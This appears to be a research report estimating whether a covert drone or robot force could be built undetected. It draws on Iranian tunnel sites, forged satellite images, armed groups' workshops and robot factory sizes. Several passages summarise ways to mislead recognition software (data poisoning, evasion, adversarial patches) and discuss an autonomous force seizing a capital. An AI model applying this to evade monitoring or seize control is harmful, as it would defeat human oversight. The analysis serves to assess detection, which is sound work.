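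### Counting vehicles at Natanz

After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, Iran itself announced that it would build a replacement underground nearby, at a site now known as Pickaxe Mountain. Researchers at Stanford University then used software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images taken between May 2018 and May 2021. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* reports that they dated the start of work to between 30 August and 14 September 2020, and saw nine times as many vehicles over the next three months.

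Traffic fell in the spring of 2021, and builders hardened the roads and added a car park. The researchers took this to mean that most of the construction was over and that centrifuge assembly might begin in 18 months to two years, or by about mid-2023. But the CSIS study dates heavy construction to 2020 through April 2024, and builders were still at work in the summer of 2026. The researchers had used vehicle counts to date the start of the project to within about two weeks, but their forecast of its completion was wrong by more than three years.

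CSIS combined six years of free radar images of Iran's Pickaxe Mountain site with sharper photographs from July and August 2026. Since January 2026, the radar had shown more activity on the site's roads than at any earlier time, while less fresh soil was appearing and builders were removing the rock heaps. CSIS concluded that Iran had probably moved from digging to fitting out the interior. It could neither confirm nor refute the claim in Asharq Al-Awsat's just-published *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*. CSIS doubted that the site could enrich uranium yet, because it saw only construction vehicles and no tighter security inside the perimeter.

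Analysts also disagree about how deep the tunnels are. Experts at the James Martin Center in California estimated 80 to 100 metres from the rock heaps and other satellite data, and the Institute for Science and International Security thought the tunnels might go deeper. CSIS objects that a tunnel leaves the same volume of rock whether it runs level, up or down. CSIS is right that the volume of the heaps doesn't show depth, but the Martin Center did not rely on the heaps alone.

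A smaller complex, which the Institute for Science and International Security first revealed in 2007, lies next to the new tunnels, according to the Institute's *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Tunnel Complex*. Albright and colleagues noted in 2025 that Iran had never explained what the smaller complex was for, although outsiders had known its location for eighteen years.

### Isfahan since the 2025 strikes

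Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Many analysts expect the plant to be in a tunnel complex whose entrances American cruise missiles hit. In November 2025, Albright and colleagues saw that Iran had put thick barriers in front of the northern entrance and rerouted the road around them. They inferred that the complex was in use or soon would be, and might house the plant, a stock of highly enriched uranium, or both. The following March, IAEA head Grossi said the plant might be "simply an empty hall" (The National, 2026), which would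 also be consistent with the images.

Analysts can read too much into satellite images of a few lorries, as the hunt for Iran's uranium shows. Just before the American strikes, satellites photographed lorries at the tunnels of Isfahan and Fordow. Some seemed to be helping to seal the entrances, but Albright thought others were taking material away. "One would assume that any enriched uranium stocks were hauled away," he said in Boise State Public Radio's *Satellites show damage to Iran's nuclear program* (2025). By November the IAEA had assessed that the stocks had not left the three sites where Iran kept them.

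In March 2026, two publications examined a satellite image from 9 June 2025 of a lorry carrying 18 containers outside the Isfahan tunnels. *Iran likely transferred highly enriched uranium to Isfahan before the June strikes* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) argued that uranium was arriving. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which published the analysis, put the possible load at up to 540 kilograms, perhaps the whole stock. But some of the experts in *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025* (Balluffier, 2026) raised the possibility that Iran had meant the lorry to be seen.

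Satellites are better at showing whether anyone has opened a blocked tunnel, but the timing of the image matters. An image from 9 July 2025 showed all three Isfahan entrances blocked and no digging machinery. According to Iran International, analysts thought Iran would have to clear about 20 metres of rubble or soil to get in, which would be highly visible. But in November, Albright and colleagues wrote that Iran had probably reached the northern entrance in late June and closed it again while rebuilding it, which the July image alone would not have revealed.

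### A mountain between two nuclear sites

In November 2026 analysts drew attention to another tunnel project, near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. In *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, Lair (2026) credits a Twitter user with finding it and dates the start of construction to January 2026. The Institute dates it to December 2025. The project therefore went publicly unnoticed for at least ten months in one of the most closely watched parts of the world, though governments may have spotted it sooner.

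Daily images of the area had existed all along. James Crawford, whose company made the software that counted vehicles at Natanz, once estimated that examining images of the whole Earth every day would take 8 million analysts. Once Lair had a location, Lair could reconstruct the dig in detail from the archive. Iran dug the first tunnels on the western side, where the excavated rock was reddish instead of the grey and gold found elsewhere, and abandoned them after a few months, perhaps because the ground was unsuitable.

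Lair thinks the site is a missile base because its location and entrances are like those of other Iranian missile bases. He would be more confident if Iran added the garages and missile checkout buildings that such bases have, and would reconsider if Iran finished the site without them. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reports that the Institute says it cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. Both positions are reasonable while the site is still mostly roads, walls and holes.

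### When digging is worth it

A tunnel can still be worth building even if a state expects others to find it. Rivals may argue for years about what is inside, and to bomb it, they need to know its layout as well as its location. But construction can take years. Pickaxe Mountain was apparently still unfinished six years after work began. States with many other tunnels, such as Iran and North Korea, have a further advantage because each new tunnel has several plausible explanations.

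A private group hiding from its own government would gain much less from building underground. Granite protects a plant from bombs and cameras, but police with a warrant can still enter it. Digging would also give the government more time to find the group. If tunnelling stretched the hypothetical drone plant's eighteen months to five years, the exposure rate would have to fall from 0.46 to 0.14 a year to keep an even chance of staying hidden, yet the digging would be the most conspicuous part of the project.

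Excavating an underground drone hall of 10,000 square metres with 8-metre ceilings would produce about 120,000 cubic metres of broken rock. Removing it within a year would take about 33 lorry loads a day, at 10 cubic metres each. The company would also need explosives or tunnelling machines, a place to dump the rock and, in most countries, permits. Neighbours would probably complain about the lorries well before anyone suspected drone production.

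Using an existing cavern would avoid the digging, and businesses already rent warehouse space in former limestone mines under Kansas City. But a tenant there has a landlord, an electricity bill and fire inspections, much like a tenant in a disused washing-machine plant.

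## Camouflage, decoys and fake imagery

A builder who can't put a plant underground can still mislead the people looking for it. The main methods are hiding an object, imitating one, disguising a real site's purpose, and corrupting the image or the software that analyzes it.

### Four historical cases

India hid its preparations for the May 1998 nuclear tests at Pokhran, a desert site where American satellites had photographed similar preparations in 1995. American diplomats had used those pictures to press India to stop, which also gave Indian officials some idea of what the satellites could see. Three years later the Indian teams worked mostly at night, and US intelligence gave no warning. A review led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah put much of the blame on American assumptions. Officials and analysts had not taken the new Indian government's election promise on nuclear weapons seriously,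 so they had less reason to look closely.

In 1944 the Allies invented an army group to make Germany expect the invasion of France near Calais instead of in Normandy. They put dummy landing craft along the coast of eastern and south-eastern England and broadcast the fictitious group's radio traffic. British intelligence also controlled the German agents who reported on it. German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the Normandy landings.

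The CIA had the ship Hughes Glomar Explorer built openly in the early 1970s. As cover, the billionaire Howard Hughes pretended that he owned it and would use it to mine the seabed. In the summer of 1974 it raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. Soviet ships watched from nearby, but their crews apparently didn't realise what was happening. The story began to reach the press the following February, after a burglary at one of Hughes's offices drew in the police and then reporters.

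DW's *Fact check* (2026) cites Russia's fakes about Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Russian state television showed what it called a satellite photograph of a Ukrainian fighter attacking the airliner. Online investigators soon matched the ground in the picture to a Google Earth image from 2012.

### Detecting synthetic satellite images

Software that detects forged satellite images works much better on familiar kinds of forgery. For *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) trained neural networks on more than 130,000 real and fake images, and the best one classified 95 per cent of the test images correctly. But older image generators made the fakes, and the test images came from the same two collections as the training images.

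Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States designed a harder test in *GDD*. They assembled 18,410 images, with real pictures from six collections and fakes from eight recent generators, and altered parts of some of the real ones. They trained five detectors and tested them under three conditions.

| Test images | Accuracy of the five detectors |
|---|---|
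| Familiar sources and generators | 65–99% |
| Familiar sources, new generators | 63–89% |
| New sources and new generators | 69–82% |

In the hardest test, the best detector correctly classified 93 per cent of the genuine images and 72 per cent of the fakes. If 10 of every 1,000 images an analyst receives were fake, it would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 69 genuine ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged images would be fake. Another detector wrongly flagged nearly half of the genuine images from unfamiliar sources, which would make it almost useless to an investigator who had just started buying from a new satellite company.

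Partial alterations matter more for a hidden plant, because a forger might remove one building and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Arndt and colleagues also tested a program that marks altered pixels. When trained on an earlier collection, it had an F1 score of 95 per cent on similar images but only 27 per cent on the new collection. Training it on the new collection raised the lower score to 80 per cent.

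### Misleading recognition software

Someone who cannot alter an image may still be able to mislead the software that analyzes it. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reviews such threats, and *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025) lists four. Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from. Model evasion gives a trained model an input it will misread. Data inference reveals the training data, and model extraction reveals how the model works, either of which might help an attacker prepare an evasion.

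Experiments on evasion have had mixed results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed coloured patterns to lower a detector's confidence that an object was a car. Adding the patterns digitally to aerial photographs cut the detector's score on a standard accuracy measure from 56 per cent to between 6 and 11 per cent. Random patterns cut it to between 20 and 40 per cent, so visual clutter alone explains a good part of the drop.

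The outdoor results, which Woo and Lee attribute to a 2022 study, varied much more. Printed patterns cut the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and where the pattern was. Patterns on the roof generally worked better outdoors than patterns on the ground around the car, which had reduced confidence most in the digital test.

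Even these results probably overstate the danger to satellite analysis. The attackers knew everything about the detector, a 2018 model, and the camera was only 40 to 60 metres up. The printed roof pattern, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, would cover about 11 pixels in a satellite image with a resolution of 30 centimetres, too few to preserve much of its detail. A person looking at the original photographs would also have recognised the car and noticed the pattern on its roof.

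In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, Zaveri and Maiya (2026) tested 20 models on three kinds of manipulation. The models had the most trouble telling genuine images from those with subtle digital changes to individual pixels. They generally did better with AI-generated content and printed-style patches, provided the test images resembled their training data. But an attacker can change pixels only after the satellite has taken the picture, and a company hiding a factory would not normally have access to the provider's files.

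### Fake images of the Iran war

Fake satellite images circulated during the conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, according to DW, and became far more common after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that the New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos, not only satellite images, in the first two weeks of the war. Most of the fakes were pro-Iranian. German news outlets, including Der Spiegel, also published AI-generated images that reached them through an Iranian agency network.

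The Tehran Times, a state-linked Iranian newspaper, posted before-and-after pictures of an American radar in Qatar that a drone had supposedly destroyed, and the post had more than 950,000 views. DW found that the first picture showed a US naval base in Bahrain and matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. The second contained buildings missing from the first, and AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that it carried a digital watermark from Google's AI tools. Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed the damage.

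Another forger used the name of MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images, to post a picture of a burning refinery in Qatar. The explosions were all at nearly the same stage, which suggested that someone had copied one several times. Google Earth also had a picture of the same oil tanks without the smoke. MizarVision said it had no account on X.

A second source of images can show faster whether a picture is real. When pictures online showed the airport terminal in Niamey, Niger, on fire, the American satellite company Vantor checked its own images and found that the pictures were fake, according to Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. Mismatched shadows can also expose a forgery, but archives, watermarks and other providers' images were more useful in these cases.

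These forgers invented or exaggerated damage for social media users. Hiding a factory with a fake image would be much harder, because investigators usually get images directly from the provider and can buy another company's image of the same place.

### When providers withhold images

A government that can stop investigators from buying images does not need to forge them. In March 2025 the United States briefly suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme. A year later, restrictions on images of the Middle East affected journalists and researchers generally.

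Planet Labs has about 200 satellites that together can photograph much of the Earth every day, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. Soon after the Iran war began, the company delayed the release of its Middle East images by four days. It lengthened the delay to two weeks on 10 March (Arana (2026), in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). On 4 April it said it would withhold images taken since 9 March until the conflict ended, as the US government had requested, and would release others only case by case (Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Vantor set its own limits on who could buy images of the region, and said the government had not contacted it.

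In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored access. But Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) described limits in November that covered much of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, so either the restrictions had returned or some had never ended. According to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), the American government feared that Iran would use the images to target US troops. The fear is reasonable, but earlier images had also shown more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted.

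Investigators have adapted by using older images and other kinds of evidence. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, says in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that archived pictures still help establish where someone filmed a video. But without recent images, Bellingcat has to qualify its findings more heavily. Abdel-Ghani describes a similar problem with a tool that tracks destruction in Gaza by combining European Space Agency images with sharper American ones. Without the sharper images, investigators have more trouble working out what kind of building a strike destroyed and which weapon hit it, though their ability to detect the destruction is less affected.

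The United States also does not control every supplier. Two days before the war, MizarVision published labelled images of American fighter jets at an Israeli air base. The company owns no satellites and buys its images from Western and other providers, according to Asia Times.

A two-week delay in releasing satellite images would hardly matter to someone trying to stop an eighteen-month buildup, but an indefinite block might. Planet's first block covered about four of the months when Iran's tunnel project near Behjatabad went unnoticed by the public, though nobody has shown that the block delayed its discovery.

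### Why fooling one kind of observer is not enough

Observers often find a large disguised structure but take longer to work out what it is, as American analysts did with Syria's reactor.

Covers can even help observers. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026) recounts that open-source researchers discovered 320 new Chinese missile silos in 2021. China had put large domes over many of the construction sites. Researchers had already seen similar domes at a Chinese missile training area, so they recognized the rows of domes in the desert as probable silo sites. India hid its work at Pokhran more successfully, but it only had to conceal a short period of work at an existing site.

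Allison and Herzog give concealment a single score in their model, but a real builder has to mislead each kind of observer separately. Suppose the hypothetical drone plant has an even chance of staying hidden long enough, and satellite images account for a third of its exposure rate. Perfect camouflage would raise its chance to only 63 per cent, because employees, suppliers and officials could still expose it. Similarly, Iraq's rough-cast iron cores helped mislead customs officers but could not stop an engineer from telling inspectors about the plant.

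Deceptions aimed at different observers also have to be consistent with one another. The Allies managed this in 1944 because they controlled the agents and the radio traffic as well as the dummies, and Germany had few other ways to check. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese military writing that recommends attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power together, and changing how a vehicle looks to radar, heat sensors and cameras. This doctrine is not evidence that the approach works. Following it would also take more people and equipment than deceiving a single sensor, which would create more chances of a leak.

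Investigators looking for a private drone plant will probably find a working business, as the Soviet crews thought they had in 1974. They are unlikely to find dummy lorries or a painted roof, which would only make an ordinary factory look suspicious. If the company really sells crop sprayers, its satellite image, electricity bill and customer list may all be genuine. Investigators would then need evidence that the sprayer business doesn't explain, such as an employee's description of what happens on the night shift.

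## Weapons and drone workshops run under heavy surveillance

Some weapons makers have kept producing without a genuine business as cover, even though capable states watched them with aircraft, informers and intercepts, and often bombed them. They are the best evidence that small workshops can survive close surveillance, although most of them were not really secret.

### Islamic State's production lines near Mosul

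Islamic State, the jihadist group that captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, made mortar rounds and rockets in the area until Iraqi forces drove it out in 2016–17. An American-led coalition watched and bombed the group for most of that time. In November 2016 investigators followed Iraqi troops into the city's eastern outskirts and examined six weapons sites in six days. Conflict Armament Research's *Standardisation and quality control in Islamic State’s military production* (2016) describes the sites, which ranged from workshops of about 30 square metres to foundries of about 10,000 square metres, as big as the hypothetical drone hall.

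The investigators counted more than 5,000 unfinished mortar rounds and rockets, and estimated that the group had made tens of thousands in the months before the Iraqi offensive. Most of the finished rounds they saw carried labels from October 2016, the month the battle for the city began. Each site handled one stage of the work. A central office issued the specifications and checked the results, usually to a tenth of a millimetre, so that ammunition from one town would fit weapons from another.

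The coalition knew that Islamic State made weapons, and its strike reports often listed bomb factories. The scale was harder to judge from outside. Conflict Armament Research had spent 29 months examining weapons along the front lines and had called the production "quasi-industrial". After seeing the sites near Mosul, it decided the term was too weak. The group also bought chemicals in bulk, mostly in Turkey, and the investigators thought such orders would be highly visible in sales records.

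Islamic State could keep working because it governed the city, so Iraqi police could not inspect its foundries. The coalition also could not bomb every building that looked industrial, because more than a million people lived around the workshops.

### Rockets from Gaza

Gaza was easier to watch because it covers only about 365 square kilometres, and Israel and Egypt have controlled its borders since the Islamist movement Hamas took power there in 2007. Israel also knew a lot about the rocket makers. In 2014 a senior Israeli intelligence officer described about 70 makeshift factories with 250 workers and a few dozen engineers and chemists, according to Gulf News' *From Gaza, an array of makeshift rockets packs a counterpunch*. The Israeli military thought Hamas and other groups had 10,000 rockets, about twice as many as at the end of the previous war some twenty months earlier. That is an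 increase of about 250 rockets a month, or one per worker, though some were imported.

Israel said its bombing that summer destroyed between a third and half of the stock. By 2021 its intelligence services estimated the stock at 30,000 rockets and mortar rounds, according to a newspaper article archived as News Sniffer's *Gaza’s Rockets*. The later figure includes mortar rounds, so the arsenal may not have tripled, but it had clearly recovered. Closing smuggling tunnels had encouraged local production, which was harder to reach. Los Angeles Times' *How Hamas amassed thousands of rockets to strike at Israel* (2021) describes how this production picked up after Egypt closed hundreds of tunnels.

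Israeli troops got a closer look at Hamas's weapons production after the group attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Warrick and Morris report in *Hamas built an underground war machine to ensure its own survival* that the army found mostly small workshops, which one American specialist called "essentially labs with lathes". It did not find the big underground factories or large stocks of Iranian rockets that many analysts had expected. The army concluded that Hamas had produced up to 80 per cent of its weapons in Gaza. The largest complex was a chain of workshops and warehouses extending for nearly half a mile under and around a crowded district of Khan Younis. Most imported weapons and parts had come by road, through crossings that Egypt and Israel controlled.

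Israel counted the workshops fairly confidently in 2014 but still misjudged how the industry worked nine years later. That mistake does not explain why the October attack surprised Israel. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, Israeli military intelligence had both strategic and tactical warning of a large attack. Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, had promised Israelis "endless rockets" at a rally ten months earlier.

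Hamas has apparently resumed production despite the destruction of much of Gaza. In July 2026 the Israeli army said that Hamas was making hundreds of explosive devices and rockets a month, according to Israel National News' *IDF warns* (2026). Reports from October seem to conflict. *What's behind Hamas's threat, and can it strike Israel?* (Eichner and Ben Kimon, 2026) cites officials who said that Hamas was stockpiling weapons but was too weak to repeat the 2023 attack on the same scale, while the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas unable to rebuild weapons arsenal, preparing attacks on IDF* suggests that the stockpiling was failing. Both could be right, since even if Hamas made 500 rockets a month and used none, it would need five years to get back to 30,000.

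### Finding one workshop and finding them all

Dispersing an industry can keep most of its workshops hidden, but it does not keep the industry secret. Suppose a group runs 70 workshops, and each year its enemy has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each one. In a given year the enemy misses 63 of them on average, but the chance that it finds none is less than one in a thousand.

Dispersal suited Hamas because losing one workshop to an air strike left the others running. It would work poorly for a company hiding from its own government, because police who found one workshop could question the staff, read the accounts and follow deliveries to the other 69. Dispersal therefore protects builders who can keep operating after being found, and a group that governs territory is much more likely to be able to do so.

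### Drones hidden in Russia and Iran

Two operations in June 2025 came much closer to a secret buildup, because the target governments apparently did not find the drones until the attacks began.

On 1 June 2025, small Ukrainian drones flew out of lorries near several Russian air bases. *June 1, 2025*, the Security Service of Ukraine's official account, reports that 117 drones struck four airfields and destroyed 41 aircraft after more than a year and a half of secret preparation. The defence publisher Janes quotes President Zelensky as saying the preparation took "a year, six months, and nine days". The Russian drivers did not know what they were carrying, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's Trojan Horse Strike Scorches Putin*.

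The damage was almost certainly smaller than Ukraine's official claim of 41 aircraft destroyed. A NATO official estimated that the drones had damaged 40 aircraft, at least 10 to 13 of them beyond repair, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025). American officials thought the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10, according to Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). Ukraine's figure is close to NATO's if it includes damaged aircraft. The American figure is lower either way, but all three sources support a loss of around ten aircraft or more.

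The preparation time is easier to accept, and it matches the eighteen months that the hypothetical drone plant needs, but it is a poor guide to how long such a plant could stay hidden in Russia. Planning in Kyiv presumably took some of that time, and Ukraine had a huge drone industry at home, so it did not need to build a factory in Russia. It had to hide only a small team and 117 drones there, about 1 per cent of the 10,000 drones that Davidson guessed a coup might need.

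Israel's operation began on 13 June, when teams inside Iran attacked air defences and missile launchers as Israeli aircraft started bombing. Accounts of the preparation range from months to years, mainly because they describe different things. FDD's *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025) reports that Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, spent months bringing in parts for hundreds of small drones. A Wall Street Journal account summarised in Ynet's *In suitcases and trucks* describes several years of preparation, including earlier work to locate missile stores and choose positions. ProPublica reports more than a year of planning for the attack and about five months of training.

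ProPublica also reports that about 70 commandos, all Iranians or recruits from neighbouring countries, took part on the first night. Elsewhere it describes two groups, each with 14 teams of four to six people. Each group would then have had 56 to 84 members, so the figure of 70 fits the first group alone, and the whole force was probably about twice as large.

The claims about what the teams achieved deserve more caution. The account comes from ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials, one of whom said the teams had destroyed every air-defence battery assigned to them. Iranian media reported that the infiltrators missed their targets and fled without their equipment. Israeli aircraft operated very freely over Tehran, which fits the Israeli version better, but the air force had also destroyed many of Iran's defences the previous year.

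After the attack, Iran began a large hunt for spies, which probably caught innocent people too, according to New Lines Magazine's *Why the U.S.-Israel Intelligence Campaign Matters Even More Than Bombs*. A government that has missed one hidden force may start seeing others where there are none, much as American analysts did with Iraq in 2003.

Both operations show that a capable intelligence service can hide a few hundred drones in a hostile police state. Neither left anyone behind to hold territory. The drones helped the attackers succeed for one morning, and the armies and air forces of Ukraine and Israel had to do the rest of the fighting.

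### Aum Shinrikyo's rifles and nerve agent

Of these cases, the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo is the closest to a company hiding from its own government, because it had no territory and no state behind it. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) reports that the sect had about 50,000 members, most of them in Russia, and assets of more than $1 billion.

The sect's attempt to arm itself with rifles failed. A former member told a Tokyo court that its leader, Shoko Asahara, sent five followers to Russia in February 1993 to study an army rifle and a year later ordered 1,000 copies made. By January 1995 the sect had only one, which police seized that May. The Japan Times' *Cultist says Asahara ordered 1000 machineguns be made* (2000) reports that the rifle was thought to be crude and useless.

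The sect got further with the nerve agent sarin. It killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, then killed 14 and injured thousands on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The sarin used in Tokyo was of poor quality, and the sect had no good way of spreading it. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that experts told Senate staff the attack could have killed tens of thousands without these mistakes. The sect's poor engineering protected Tokyo more than the police did, and that protection may weaken if AI systems come to supply good practical engineering advice.

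The police had plenty of warning, as families had been complaining about kidnappings and assaults by the sect since 1989. The table covers the last nine months before the search, and most of its dates come from The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July 1994 | A strong odour spreads near the sect's compound in Yamanashi, and the sect refuses to let police in |
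| 16 November 1994 | A police laboratory reports traces of sarin in soil from near the compound |
| 25 November 1994 | The national police draft a plan to search within two to three months |
| 15 December 1994 | Senior officials meet for an hour and decide that a search would be premature |
| 1 January 1995 | The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reports the sarin traces |
| 24 February 1995 | The national police decide to search in early March with about 3,000 officers |
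| 28 February 1995 | Sect members abduct a man in Tokyo |
| 17 March 1995 | Police effectively settle on 22 March |
| 20 March 1995 | The sect attacks the subway |
| 22 March 1995 | Police search the compound |

Japan's police took 126 days after the laboratory report to carry out a search, though a government with a warrant can in theory search a building in an afternoon. *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* reviews the interviews and book in which Takashi Kakimi, who ran the national police agency's criminal bureau at the time, explained the delay. Officials feared that a raid on a sarin plant would kill officers, and they needed protective clothing from the military. Only three prefectural forces had cases against the sect, and they worked without talking to each other. Tokyo's force had the detectives and equipment but no case of its own until the abduction. The police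 planned to base the search on two cases of unlawful confinement, but did not think they had enough evidence to arrest anyone for either. Hirata (2001), a lawyer who campaigned against the sect, argues that the authorities should stop using a group's religious status as a reason not to act.

These were ordinary, mostly defensible reasons, but Kakimi still feels "responsible for our indecision". The delay also gave the sect time to learn that a raid was coming and attack the subway to disrupt it. Six of its followers worked for the Tokyo police, so one of them may have leaked the plan. A government that identifies an armed group and then prepares slowly may provoke it into using the weapons it already has.

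### Syria's rebels reach Damascus

Of all these producers, only the Syrian rebels later took over a country. Their strongest faction, the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), governed a mini-state of 3 to 4 million people around Idlib in the north-west, according to a Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that an HTS commander said the group began making drones in 2019. Lawfare dates the first experiments about five years earlier and describes hard-to-detect workshops in houses, garages, converted schools and warehouses.

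HTS and its allies attacked on 27 November 2024. Aleppo fell within days, and President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December. The Syria specialist Charles Lister estimated that the drone unit carried out as many as 20 strikes a day, which would make at most about 240 over the campaign. Drones killed several senior officers and hit a command meeting.

This is the strongest evidence that workshops can supply more than raids and terror. A few hundred drones, many of them homemade, helped bring down a government that had survived thirteen years of civil war. It also gives some support to Davidson's guess that a small force could take a capital, at least if the defenders do not want to fight. Assad's soldiers were badly paid, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had just weakened Assad's ally Hezbollah.

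The drones were only part of the force. EUAA's *Tactics and weapons used* notes that the rebels also had medium and heavy weapons and support from Turkish-backed factions. Arms had been pouring into Syria since 2011. HTS had a military academy run by army deserters, according to PISM (2024), a Polish research institute. Ukraine reportedly sent about 20 experienced drone operators and 150 drones a few weeks before the offensive, according to DroneXL's *How Drone Warfare Transformed Syria’s Civil War* (2024).

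Very little of this was secret. The same article describes reports in which Syrian military intelligence complained of "relentless drone attacks" the army could not counter. It also mentions a warehouse in Idlib that held at least 200 drones. Assad's side was using drones too, and sent 201 into civilian areas in about five weeks that autumn, according to Syria Weekly's *SPECIAL* (2024). The government had known about the rebel force for years, but the date of the attack was much better hidden, perhaps because the rebels chose it so late. Lister's sources said the rebels decided on 25 November, two days before the attack began, so the government had at most that long to discover the date.

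Islamic State, Hamas and HTS each built most of its weapons industry after gaining control of territory. Islamic State took Mosul before it built the production system that investigators found there. Hamas had made crude rockets since 2001, but its arsenal grew large only after it controlled Gaza. HTS already dominated Idlib by the time it says drone production began. A conspirator in a functioning state would have to build the industry before taking control, or find a patron, as the Russian private army Wagner did.

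HTS needed more than its fighters to hold Syria. Within days of the fall of Damascus, the head of the HTS government in Idlib became caretaker prime minister, and the group brought in its own police and officials, but Kurdish-led forces still held the north-east. Someone who seized a capital with drones from a secret factory would have no such government to draw on and would need the existing police and civil servants to obey them.

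## How large a footprint an autonomous force would leave

How much industry a secret force needs depends on its purpose. Three purposes lead to very different sizes, and all the ranges are assumptions.

A surprise strike on particular people or bases might take 100 to 1,000 long-range drones. Ukraine used 117 small drones against Russian airfields, and Israel smuggled parts for hundreds into Iran. Controlling a capital for several days might take 5,000 to 20,000 machines (Davidson guessed 10,000). Most could be small drones, with some ground robots to guard doors and search buildings.

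The force needed for lasting control of a country is the hardest to estimate. An often-quoted but much-disputed rule of thumb from the study of occupations is 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 400,000 for a country of 20 million. A robot that worked nearly all 168 hours of the week could replace about four people working 40-hour weeks, so the equivalent force would range from 100,000 ground robots to 400,000 if each replaced only one person. A new ruler would need far fewer if the existing police obeyed.

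### What Alabuga implies for drones

Bermudez and colleagues give sizes for the four assembly buildings at Alabuga, which total about 117,600 square metres. If the factory makes 5,500 drones a month, as reported, it has about 21 square metres of assembly buildings for every drone it makes per month. Adding the other measured halls and warehouses brings the total to about 323,000 square metres, or 59 square metres for every drone made per month.

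A Geran-2 weighs about 200 kilograms, so monthly output weighs about 1,100 tonnes. At 20 tonnes per lorry, that is 55 loads a month, or fewer than two a day. Actual traffic must be higher, because the parts, which weigh at least as much as the finished drones, also have to be delivered, and winged drones fill a lorry long before they reach its weight limit. If only 20 fit in each lorry, which is a guess, the finished drones alone would need about nine lorries a day.

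At 21 square metres for each drone built per month, a builder who wanted 1,000 such drones in a year would need about 1,800 square metres for assembly. This excludes parts suppliers, storage, testing and explosives. Explosives would be the hardest to explain. The drone's warhead weighs up to 90 kilograms, so 1,000 drones could need 90 tonnes of warheads, and a company that makes crop sprayers has no reason to buy explosives.

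### What robot factories imply for ground robots

Several companies have opened humanoid robot factories in 2026 and published their sizes. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTECH began production in September at a 14,000-square-metre plant planned to make more than 10,000 robots a year. At one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of single shifts. Running day and night, the plant could in principle make more than 50,000 a year if enough parts arrived.

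EngineAI (2026) describes a similar plant in Shenzhen that covers 12,000 square metres and makes a robot every 15 minutes. The American company 1X has a smaller factory in Hayward, California, that covers 5,388 square metres (Oitzman, 2026, *1X begins production of NEO humanoids in California facility*). 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) gives a capacity of up to 10,000 robots a year, but is inconsistent about whether that figure includes a second plant.

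A factory's capacity can exceed its actual output. UBTECH sold only 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, before its new plant opened. 1X had made 17,000 motors at Hayward by the end of April. Each hand on its robot has 22 separate movements. If each movement needs its own motor, 17,000 motors would supply the hands of fewer than 400 robots. Tesla has begun making humanoids in California, but *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that customers may have to wait until 2027.

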